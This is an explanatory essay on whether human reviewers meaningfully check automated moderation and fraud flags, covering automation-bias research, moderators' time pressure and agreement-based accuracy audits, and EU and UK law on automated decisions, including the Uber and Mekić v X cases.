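*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) is a well-known study of a child-welfare hotline where staff used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Some of the displayed scores were wrong. Staff were less likely to follow these, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval, as Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* They did not catch every wrong score.

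The most likely explanation is that the hotline staff had other information. The call contained specific allegations, and staff could look up records about the family, so a score that didn't fit would stand out. A moderator who sees one photograph and a label has much less to compare the label with. The hotline staff were also making the decision themselves, with the score as an aid, whereas a moderator usually starts with an accusation and has to decide whether to withdraw it.

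Lee and colleagues also describe research on call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percent between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation, and the screeners' decisions reduced it to 9 percent. This doesn't establish that each override was correct, but the gap probably wouldn't have narrowed so much if the screeners had simply followed the score.

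Lee and colleagues ran an experiment during a real admissions cycle at a selective US university. They built two similarly accurate models that scored each applicant from 1 to 10 on the likelihood of admission. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. The two scores differed for 14,305 applicants, or 73 percent, so chance determined whether officers saw the higher or the lower one.

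Seeing the higher score raised the probability of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The effect did not become consistently larger when the models disagreed more. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and other material that the score could not capture. The university told them to use the score as a rough guide to where to focus, and it did not admit or reject anyone on the score alone.

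The result is reassuring but less decisive than it sounds. Given the reported margin of error, the true effect could be anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about 1.1 percentage points. Only about 4 percent of applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of that size would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. Officers also saw a score for everyone, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done without one. Most of the disagreements were small, and showing an officer a 6 instead of a 5 is a much weaker intervention than labelling an account "child exploitation".

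People can also ignore advice they should have taken. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 92 percent. Some doctors may have asked it the wrong questions, but they should have done much better if they had deferred to it. Lee and colleagues cite experiments on "algorithm aversion", in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake gave its forecasts less weight, even when it still outperformed the human alternative.

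### Following the machine selectively

A reviewer who often overrules a machine may still overrule it in the wrong cases. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* describes selective adherence, in which people follow automated advice when it agrees with their stereotypes. A sanctions analyst might quickly clear a false match on a familiar English name but uphold an equally weak one on an Arabic name. The analyst's overall record would show plenty of independent judgment, even though the analyst had wrongly deferred to the machine in the second case.

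Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias and selective adherence in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, a set of experiments in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction described as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In one experiment, they followed advice more when it matched stereotypes about a group, regardless of its source. This pattern did not appear in a later experiment with civil servants, which took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

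These experiments, often used as evidence against automation bias, tested only whether people trust a machine more than a human adviser. That is a narrower question than the one the medical studies addressed. Someone could follow both equally and still uphold many wrong flags. The result is worrying for appeals, because the second reviewer in the tea case sees a colleague's decision as well as the machine's. If people follow human advice just as readily, the colleague's mistaken approval makes the second reviewer more likely to repeat the error.

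Evidence from the courts is equally mixed. Lee and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which higher risk scores led to longer sentences. Judges were still lenient with young defendants who had high scores, and used the scores less over time. In Kentucky, a reform gave judges a default bail recommendation based on risk scores. Judges were more likely to override it with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Discretion helped some defendants and harmed others, so the number of overrides alone is a poor measure of whether human review is working.

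### From the cockpit to the moderation queue

None of the experiments above tested content moderators deciding on bans or fraud analysts deciding whether to release payments. The closest to content moderation was the labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, in which online workers agreed with GPT-4 far more often after seeing its suggestions. Those workers had no account history to examine and could not ban anyone. How well the other results apply to moderators and fraud analysts depends on how their jobs differ from the tasks tested.

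Skitka's students had to steer, read a map and watch gauges at the same time. A moderator normally judges one item at a time, so divided attention should cause fewer errors. But moderators can still show automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues note that researchers have also found it in people with only one task, perhaps because a machine's output can be hard to verify. A moderator can check the tea listing in a minute, but would have to call the employer to check a newspaper's job advertisement.

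The students also had instruments they knew to be right, so they could see the correct answer even when they followed a wrong instruction. Moderators often have no such source to check. Google's reviewers may never have seen Mark's messages to the clinic about his son, and without them they could have confirmed the flag even if they had no automation bias. The simulator results are more relevant to Russo, who named the dataset in his first appeal, but only if a person read that appeal.

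How often the machine is right probably matters even more. The prescribing paper notes that highly accurate automation tends to increase automation bias, which leaves people less able to catch the machine's rare failures. A moderator whose last 50 flags were all real scams has good reason to expect another scam, while an analyst who has dismissed 50 coincidental name matches has learned to expect another coincidence. This could help explain why people at Google confirmed a wrong flag and people at PayPal dismissed a correct one, although nobody has published what those reviewers had seen beforehand.

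Experience is unlikely to protect reviewers as much as it protected the best radiologists. Many banks give first-level alerts to new graduates. A moderator may judge thousands of posts a month but learn little about their mistakes unless somebody tells them which confirmations were wrong. Most people who are wrongly banned can only appeal, and the original reviewer may never hear the result.

Even where deference is strong, it doesn't account for every wrong confirmation. In the aneurysm study, inexperienced readers saw something suspicious in 11 of 30 readings of the falsely marked scans when they worked without AI, and in 23 of 30 when they saw the false marks. The marks therefore explain about half of those 23 mistaken suspicions, and the readers would probably have had the rest anyway. Among moderately experienced readers, the number rose from 12 to 16, so the marks explain about a quarter.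 To calculate the same share for its own reviewers, a platform would need to know how many of their wrongful bans they would have made without the machine's flag.

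## Why a reviewer's job favours confirming

A reviewer with no automation bias could still confirm most wrong flags. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 flags in the marketplace's explosives queue are right. A reviewer who knows this starts each case with odds of 19 to 1 that the seller broke the rule. To bring the odds down to even, the reviewer needs evidence 19 times as likely to come from an innocent seller as from a guilty one. A polite explanation isn't enough, because guilty sellers write those too. A page of brewing instructions might be enough, but only if the reviewer has time to open it, is allowed to consider it and has no reason to fear clearing the listing.

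On this view, the way companies organise reviewers' work causes many wrong confirmations. Most of the public evidence is several years old and comes from contractors who judged individual posts, many of which were reported by users rather than flagged by software. It therefore applies only indirectly to machine flags and account bans.

### Seconds per decision

Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that reviewed Facebook posts in Phoenix, Arizona, for *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* in The Verge. A moderator he calls Miguel spent less than 30 seconds on each post and judged up to 400 a day. Miguel had no formal quota, but managers asked him to explain himself when his daily total fell into the 200s. He could ask a more experienced colleague about a hard case, but that took time.

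Two former TikTok moderators described tighter limits in a lawsuit. Their original complaint alleged that they had to judge each video within 25 seconds, according to WVTF's *Former TikTok moderators sue over emotional toll of extremely disturbing videos* (2022). The *Second Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Joseph Saveri Law Firm, 2022) cites reports of 1,000 videos a day at 15 seconds each. A court let the case proceed, according to Goldman's *Court Greenlights TikTok Content Moderators’ Lawsuit* (2023), but that doesn't mean it found the moderators' allegations true.

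The evidence closest to account bans comes from a former member of Amazon's policy teams, writing on the blog of eComEngine (2016), a firm that serves Amazon sellers. The writer says that performance targets forced investigators to rush, and that for most of that year sellers got replies that showed no sign anyone had read their appeals.

Haste pushes reviewers towards whichever answer needs less checking and is easier to defend. When most flags in the queue are right, that answer is usually to confirm. Haste alone doesn't favour confirming, since a reviewer can dismiss a flag just as quickly.

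### Narrow rules and missing facts

Companies often give moderators longer rules than they publish. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found that some services write internal guidelines with extra definitions, exceptions and examples so that moderators treat unclear cases consistently. Some of the rules Newton saw were very specific. Facebook had always removed "I hate all men", but from January 2019 moderators had to leave it up if the writer had just been through a break-up. A correct removal also counted as an error if the moderator picked the wrong reason for it.

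Detailed rules leave less room for a moderator's own prejudices, but they also limit what the moderator can consider. If the marketplace's rule bans listings that mention gunpowder, a conscientious reviewer has to uphold the flag on the tea. If Google's rule depended only on whether Russo's account contained abuse material, his explanation about the dataset could not have helped him, however carefully a reviewer read it.

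Reviewers may also be unable to see the facts that would clear a user. *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams*, by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), an industry body, gives the example of an outside contractor who may be able to judge a single reported message but lacks the access needed to investigate the inbox and behaviour of a suspected child sex offender. Companies have good reasons for such limits, since few users would want a contractor to read all their messages. But the limits can also keep a wrong ban in place, because private messages may be what clears the user. Mark's messages to the clinic were the best evidence of his innocence.

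There is less evidence about whether reviewers lack the power to overturn a flag. PayPal's support staff said they could not override the block on "tardigrade", but they may not have been the people who reviewed it. Judges have the power to depart from an algorithm's recommendation. They followed it 70 percent of the time in a trial cited by *Man and machine* (2026), which also cites studies that found frequent overrides. But judges differ from moderators in too many other ways for this comparison to show how much that power matters.

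### A score for agreeing

At the Phoenix site, a moderator's "accuracy" was how often the people rechecking their decisions agreed with them. Each week, a second Cognizant employee rechecked 50 or 60 of Miguel's roughly 1,500 decisions, and Facebook's own staff rechecked some of those. The target was 95 percent, and moderators who fell below it risked losing their jobs. The site as a whole was at about 92 percent. Facebook set a 98 percent target for a site in Tampa, which regularly missed it, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay. According to the TikTok complaint, moderators had to label each video exactly as the company's own moderators and managers would have. HeraldNet's *Inside Facebook, moderators are waging a quiet battle* reports that moderators told The Washington Post that having their accuracy constantly measured put as much pressure on them as a quota.

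Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* defends such audits as a way to apply rules consistently and find gaps in them. It says that, in theory, two reviewers who see the same post would always make the same decision. Miguel objected that "accuracy is only judged by agreement". If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the audit scored his decision as correct.

Scores can reward confirming even when the auditor knows every right answer. In the queue of 1,000 flags, a reviewer who confirms everything makes 50 mistakes and scores 95 percent. A careful reviewer catches 30 of the 50 wrong flags but also wrongly clears 4 percent of the 950 right ones, or 38. Together with the 20 wrong flags still confirmed, that makes 58 mistakes and a score of 94.2 percent. If the target is 95 percent, only the careful reviewer's job is at risk. To outscore the reviewer who confirms everything,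 the careful reviewer would have to wrongly clear fewer than 30 of the right flags, or about 3.2 percent.

The gap widens if the auditor also follows the machine. The second column of scores below assumes an auditor who agrees with every flag.

| Reviewer | Auditor knows the right answers | Auditor agrees with every flag |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 95.0% | 100% |
| Careful, as above | 94.2% | 93.2% |
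| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 95.0% |

In the second column, the careful reviewer loses points for all 68 cleared flags, including the 30 flags that were wrong. Even a reviewer who made no mistakes would only just reach the target.

How strongly a reviewer would feel this pressure depends on the audit. In a weekly sample of 55 decisions, chance alone typically moves a score by about three percentage points, so nobody would notice the difference between 95 and 94.2. The 6.8-point gap in the second column means almost four extra errors a week, which a reviewer would soon notice. Newton doesn't report whether Facebook's auditors could see who or what had flagged a post.

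Compared with a reviewer who confirms every flag, the careful reviewer spares 30 innocent sellers but lets 38 guilty ones carry on. That may be better if the offence is spam and much worse if it is selling explosives. A plain accuracy score counts both kinds of error equally, whatever the offence.

When most flags are wrong, the same arithmetic favours dismissing them. If 990 of 1,000 name matches are coincidences, an analyst who dismisses everything is 99 percent accurate. A company that wants its analysts to look for the other ten has to give them a reason other than accuracy, such as a heavy penalty for missing one.

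### Blame for the account that got through

Suppose a reviewer thinks the chance that an account broke the rule is *q*. A reviewer who cares only about avoiding blame will clear the account when

*q* × (blame for clearing a bad account) < (1 − *q*) × (blame for confirming a wrong flag)

If wrongly clearing an account and wrongly upholding a ban bring equal blame, the reviewer clears any account that is more likely innocent than guilty. If clearing a bad account brings ten times as much blame, the reviewer clears only accounts with less than a 1 in 11 (about 9 percent) chance of guilt. A reviewer who is 80 percent sure that a seller is innocent will therefore uphold the ban.

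OFAC calculated a base penalty of $17 million over one customer PayPal's staff kept clearing, which shows how much more a company can lose by wrongly clearing a customer than by wrongly blocking one. In its notice, OFAC faults the employees' repeated dismissals but does not mention any punishment for them, so we can only guess how much of that pressure reaches an individual analyst.

Wrongly clearing an account is also easier to discover than wrongly banning one. An account that a reviewer wrongly clears may go on to defraud somebody, and the company can then look up who cleared it. A banned account can do nothing more, so nobody finds out how its owner would have behaved.

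Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, builds a similar asymmetry into a model of bail decisions and tests it on about 131,000 cases in Kentucky. Judges there could already learn whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation to release defendants without money bail if they were rated low or moderate, as about 90 percent were. Judges could override it by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The recommendation added no information about the defendant beyond the risk level, so if judges used algorithms only for information, their decisions should not have changed.

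Where the law made a recommendation, judges' decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50 percent compared with high-risk cases, where it made none. Part of this rise may have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law made them part of every bail decision. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases, and that the recommendation alone raised such decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cut-off.

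Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation share the blame with whoever wrote it if a released defendant commits another crime. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) describes the same motive in a theoretical model. Its decision-maker bears an extra personal penalty for any error made by going against the recommendation, and so follows it too often. A school therapist quoted by Albright asked "and you're just going to let them go?" when describing the problem of overruling a high-risk warning.

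The Kentucky result is strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information, but weaker evidence that fear of blame was the reason. The numbers would look much the same if judges had felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes, or had followed the recommendation out of automation bias.

A better clue is that judges in several US jurisdictions frequently override recommendations to release defendants and detain them instead (Green, 2021, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*). Automation bias should make judges follow a recommendation to release as readily as one to detain. Fear of blame explains why they resist release, though some judges may simply prefer to be harsh. If reviewers are like these judges, they will agree more readily when a machine flags an account than when it clears one.

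### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had limited control over the system, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, overriding the automatic safety system. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The plant's managers, who had known about a recurring fault in the pipes, got less attention.

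The idea fits reviewers fairly well inside a company, where they resemble those operators in some ways. A moderator who has 30 seconds and sees only part of the file on screen can lose points, and eventually a job, over mistakes that these limits made likely.

Elish's idea of the crumple zone fits the public cases poorly. When Google, Discord and Meta explained wrong bans, they mostly blamed software, and Google did not blame a person even in its admission about the review in Russo's case. Moderators are also largely invisible to the public. The Phoenix staff had signed agreements not to discuss their work for Facebook, whereas Elish expects crumple zones to form when a highly publicised accident draws attention to the operator. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry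 had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

The idea also doesn't predict that operators will always side with the machine. At Three Mile Island, people blamed the operators for overriding the automation. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention turned to the safety driver for failing to step in, although the car had misidentified the pedestrian and Uber's software had disabled the automatic braking. A reviewer who expects to take the blame has a reason to avoid whichever error the employer punishes, which is only sometimes wrongly overruling the machine.

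### Telling the job from the bias

If working conditions cause the wrong confirmations, improving those conditions should reduce them. If automation bias does, hiding the machine's verdict should work better.

| Change to the review | Wrong confirmations if the job is the cause | Wrong confirmations if bias is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| More time | Fewer | Little change, unless reviewers use it to check |
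| Fuller evidence | Fewer | Little change, because reviewers overlook or discount it |
| Equal blame for both errors | Fewer | Little change |
| Hiding the flag | Little change | Fewer |

The predictions overlap in practice. Time pressure increased the pathologists' reliance on AI, so extra time may also reduce the bias. Hiding the flag also means that a reviewer who fears blame can't use it to justify a decision. Even with the flag hidden, reviewers can infer that an account was flagged if the queue contains only flagged accounts.

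Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, come close to comparing hidden flags with extra time, though their reviewers do a very different job. Their company generates short video advertisements, and the reviewers check whether each scene shows the product correctly. AI models first flag possible faults, and the reviewers accept or reject each one.

In a set of 60 ads with 280 scenes, reviewers who saw the AI's findings marked the product as wrong in 58 percent of scenes, using the majority verdict where several people reviewed the same ad. Two people later reviewed the ads with the findings hidden and marked the product as wrong in an average of 26 percent of scenes. One of them had seen the findings in the first round two weeks earlier, and that person's rate fell from 57 to 19 percent.

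Extra time did not seem to close the gap. A typical review with the findings shown took 4.1 minutes. When the findings were hidden and reviewers spent at least that long, they still marked only 35 percent of scenes, while the first-round reviewers had marked 65 percent of scenes in the same ads. But reviewers chose how long to spend, and they may have spent longer on the ads with the most faults.

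This looks more like bias than a shortage of time, but the AI's flags also gave reviewers information. An AI that points out an extra pocket on a pair of trousers may help a reviewer notice a real fault. In a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing the AI's output, 46 percent of the product flags were right, while reviewers accepted 75 percent of the product flags in the main round. The main round probably contained more faulty scenes, so both figures can be accurate, and Agarwaal and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the acceptance was over-trust. Reviewers were willing to disagree with the AI, and rejected 153 of its 187 flags about pronunciation. The study didn't vary how the company scored or penalised reviewers, so it cannot show whether blame affected their decisions.

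Hiding the findings may also have made it harder to keep paying attention. With the findings hidden, the person who reviewed the ads both ways marked 25 percent of scenes in the first 20 ads but only 12 percent in the last 20, and the typical review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings shown, the same person marked 61 percent of scenes in the first group and 59 percent in the last. A platform that hid its flags might see fewer confirmations partly because its reviewers had stopped looking closely.

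## The legal case for a human decision, and its critics

The tea seller in the invented case wants her account back and a chance to explain herself to someone who can be persuaded. Supporters of a right to a human decision argue that companies owe her this chance even if software is more accurate on average. A person can consider a fact the software wasn't given, make an exception where a rule fits badly, and answer for the result. The idea dates back to at least 1978, when a French data law barred companies and authorities from judging someone's behaviour solely on a computer-generated profile.

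A reviewer who approves whatever is on the screen does not give the account holder a real human decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, repeated a warning that people often "rubber stamp" a computer's decision because they lack the time, context or skills to make a good one. Any law that promises a human decision therefore has to define what the reviewer must be able to do.

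### What counts as "solely" automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The article is worded as a right not to be subject to such decisions, but Metikoš (2023), a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, explains that it works as a ban. The ban has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

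Most disputes are over the word "solely". The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidance that human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. This is the usual legal definition of "meaningful human involvement".

A review can meet the test and still reach the wrong decision. If the second reviewer in the tea case read the owner's explanation, had the power to restore her shop and rejected her appeal anyway, Article 22 would probably give her nothing more. The same would be true of Mark, the father Google banned, if he had lived in the EU and the reviewers who confirmed his ban had met the test. Article 22 is most useful to people whose cases nobody examined. If a reviewer examined a wrong flag and confirmed it, the person affected has to rely on other rights, such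 as the GDPR's rights to see personal data and correct errors in it.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

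The Court wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's step counted as the decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The same problem arises when a payment firm buys fraud scores from a vendor and closes nearly every account that scores badly. The vendor may then be the legal decision-maker, even if an employee of the payment firm closes the account. It is less clear how far this reasoning applies when one company owns the classifier and employs the reviewer, because *SCHUFA* concerned two separate organisations.

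It is also hard to prove that reviewers draw strongly on a score, because agreement alone doesn't show it. In the invented explosives queue, 95 percent of the flags are right, so a reviewer who never makes a mistake would still confirm 20 in a row about 36 percent of the time. A run of 100 would be much stronger evidence, since a perfect reviewer would produce one only about 0.6 percent of the time, but a banned user normally sees only one decision.

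### Two reviewers in Kraków

Four Uber drivers challenged this kind of review in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. The fullest summary of their appeal is *Uber judgment*, by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati. Uber had permanently closed the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It told one of them what behaviour had led to the decision and gave the other three no specifics.

Uber said that people had made these decisions. Its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and then two members of a risk team investigated. Internal protocols required them to consider more than the software's signal, and they could close an account only if both agreed, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. If followed, this process involved more review than most of the banned users described earlier seem to have had.

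The district court accepted Uber's account in 2021 and found that the human involvement was meaningful. It did not test the account, because the drivers had not contested it and Dutch courts treat uncontested statements in civil cases as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the finding for three of the four drivers. The risk team worked in Kraków, Poland, and had no personal contact with the three. Uber gave no examples or figures showing that the team ever called a driver after a first warning and temporary block and then based its decision on the call, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber also did not explain how the team's work had influenced the outcome. The court was not persuaded that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers.

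The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which the court thought made real human involvement plausible.

The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. The court found that Uber had failed to show that its reviewers rejected any flags. It did not observe the reviewers or establish that they had approved every flag. Requiring Uber to provide the evidence was reasonable, because the company holds all the records. The finding also doesn't show that the three drivers were innocent or that the fourth was guilty. An interviewer can listen to a driver and still decide wrongly, but an interview at least gives the reviewer information that the software didn't have, whereas a second employee who looks at the same signal may add very little.

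Uber also argued that explaining its fraud checks would give away trade secrets and help drivers evade them. The court ruled that this could not justify withholding all information about the automated decisions. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay a €584,000 penalty, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

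A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with a French complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data regulator CNIL, Uber had used software with no human intervention to suspend drivers suspected of fraud, and to suspend or permanently remove drivers with low ratings. Uber said that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals, as reported in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*.

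The fine concerns decisions that, according to the regulator, no human took part in. CNIL's list of these decisions does not include permanent closures for fraud, the kind the four drivers had challenged. The largest Article 22 penalty described here therefore gives little guidance on how good a human review has to be. A company that reads the two cases together could conclude that having some reviewer is much safer than having none, and that it should keep records of a few interviews.

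### Protecting the reviewer

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through an app, including the self-employed. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to give a properly reasoned reply.

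The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override a decision. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for overriding one. This protection addresses reviewers who uphold flags for fear of blame more directly than any other rule discussed here. Dismissing a reviewer for a low accuracy score could arguably break the rule if the score is based on agreement with the software, though a platform would answer that it was punishing mistakes, not overrides.

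Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The deadline matters to drivers because an EU directive, unlike a regulation such as the GDPR, generally gives them no rights they can enforce directly against a private company. If a state is late, its drivers must rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and any protection in existing national employment law. The directive also doesn't help a tea shop or someone who loses a personal Instagram account.

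### Reasons first, then a complaint

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, covers those users. Article 17 requires a hosting service to give a user a statement of reasons when it removes or hides content, stops payments, or suspends or closes an account because the user supposedly broke the law or the service's terms. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule the user supposedly broke and the ways to challenge the decision. The service must also disclose whether it used automated means to detect the content or to make the decision. The tea seller would therefore have learned that software had flagged her listing. She might also have learned that the word was "gunpowder", depending on how a court interprets the duty to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible.

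The service usually writes the rule it applies. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99 percent of their moderation decisions under their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). A user can therefore receive clear reasons for a decision made under a badly drafted rule.

Article 20 gives users of all but the smallest platforms at least six months to complain, free of charge. If the complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Under Article 20(6), "appropriately qualified staff" must supervise complaint decisions, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means.

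Article 20 of the DSA differs from Article 22 of the GDPR in two ways that matter to a banned user. It covers minor decisions as well as significant ones, so users don't have to prove that losing an account affected them significantly. But it requires a person only at the complaint stage, so software can lawfully impose the original ban under the DSA. The word "supervision" is also vague. An employee who reads every complaint clearly supervises the decisions. If a model drafts 1,000 rejections and the employee managing it opens 20 of them, it is harder to say whether that employee does. Article 20 also doesn't require the platform to assign a different reviewer to the complaint or to hide the first verdict from the reviewer.

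The Dutch broadcaster NOS reported in December 2025 that Meta had blocked dozens of queer and abortion-related accounts without explanation. In a 2026 reply to members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government noted that the DSA requires platforms to give clear and specific reasons, but left it to regulators to judge whether anyone had broken the law.

### Danny Mekić and the missing account

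Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher, made the best-documented attempt to use these rights. On 11 October 2023 he posted on X, formerly Twitter, about criticism of an EU plan to automatically scan private chats for child abuse material. The post quoted Zuiderveen Borgesius and linked to a news article with the Dutch word for child pornography in its headline. X's software flagged the post as a possible breach of its child exploitation policy and restricted his whole account.

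X didn't tell him. Two days later, other users mentioned they couldn't find his account. It had stopped appearing in search suggestions, his posts were missing from search results, and people who didn't follow him no longer saw them in their timelines. Hidden restrictions like these are often called shadowbans. When Mekić, who paid for a Premium subscription, wrote to ask what had happened, he got an automatic reply saying a specialist would review his request and "may get back to you in select cases".

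X did review the restriction, found that it was wrong and lifted it on 16 October, but it didn't tell Mekić that either. The review corrected the flag within five days, although the court records don't establish whether a person carried it out. X later wrote that it had safeguards to avoid restricting journalists and researchers, and in court it described Mekić as both.

He brought two cases without a lawyer. The Amsterdam District Court (2024) ruled on the first, brought under the GDPR, on 4 July. X argued that the restriction was not an automated decision because people had chosen the system's settings. The judge rejected this because nobody had taken part in the decision to restrict this particular account. Under the ruling, there is human intervention only when a person assesses the restriction, has the power to change it and takes all relevant data into account. If X's argument had succeeded,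 almost no decision would count as automated, since people choose the words in every keyword filter.

The judge also had to decide whether five days of reduced visibility affected Mekić significantly. She found that it did, because he used the account professionally and because being linked to child abuse could have serious consequences, including a possible report to the US clearing house. X denied making such a report, and the court found insufficient evidence that it had.

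Mekić won an order requiring X to explain the automated decision and hand over his data within a month, or pay €4,000 for each day of delay. The order covered any "reputation scores" and labels attached to his account, and his entries in Guano, an internal system that records, in order, every action taken on an account. The judge explicitly did not criticise X for restricting the account while it investigated. X's mistake was to keep quiet about the restriction and then answer his questions with links to its privacy policy.

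The second ruling came a day later from a small-claims judge at the Amsterdam District Court. X had argued that the case was too complicated for a small-claims procedure and that setting up a proper contact point would cost it far more than the €5,000 limit. The judge replied that the limit applied to the value of the claim to Mekić. X's terms allowed it to suspend paid services at any time and for any reason, and the judge found this unfair to consumers, so X could not rely on those terms. The judge ruled that X had broken its contract, owed Mekić $1.87 for the days when he hadn't received the full service, and had to provide a contact point that didn't rely only on automated tools.

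The judge also found that X had broken Article 17 of the DSA, because none of its messages gave Mekić all the required information. The judge did not accept the number of posts X handled as an excuse, since the DSA places heavier duties on large platforms. But the judge refused to formally declare the breach, because by then Mekić knew why X had restricted him. In *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) called the $1.87 the first damages award under the DSA, although the judge based the award on the contract.

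X appealed the GDPR ruling. It released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out, and Mekić had received only about 10 percent of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes and ruled on 14 April 2026 that X had to disclose most of what it had hidden. X had cited a general risk that people would use the information to get around its systems, but had not shown how disclosing these labels to this user would help anyone do that. X could withhold employees' names, and also the exact times of automated actions because its response speed might be useful to people who run bots, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026).

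The log may be the part of Mekić's win that is most valuable to wrongly banned users in general. A complete record of actions on an account could show whether a person opened the case, and perhaps for how long. People in the press cases usually had to guess this. The Dutch justice ministry was cautious about the precedent. Van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, told parliament that the ruling applied existing law to particular facts, but also that companies could refuse access only in exceptional circumstances.

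The case also shows how impractical these rights can be. X lifted the restriction after five days, but Mekić was still in court two and a half years later. He was a specialist in automated decisions with the time and knowledge to represent himself. A baker whose Facebook page was blocked would probably give up after the first automatic reply. A user who spends a year on appeals before asking for the log may also find that the evidence has been deleted. Meta had kept the data on Reuven Lerner's advertising ban for only 180 days.

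### Britain and the United States

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a wider effort to simplify EU data law. Its draft would let a company rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. This would make it easier for companies to automate bans from the start, though they would still have to provide a human reviewer on request. In June 2026, the Dutch government still listed a European revision of the GDPR among its plans.

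The UK has already made a larger change with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces the general ban with permission. A company may make significant decisions by automated means if it tells the people affected and lets them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or religion. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. As in *SCHUFA*, heavy reliance on a score can therefore make a decision count as automated, and a reviewer who has little else to go on will find it hard to show that they contributed much.

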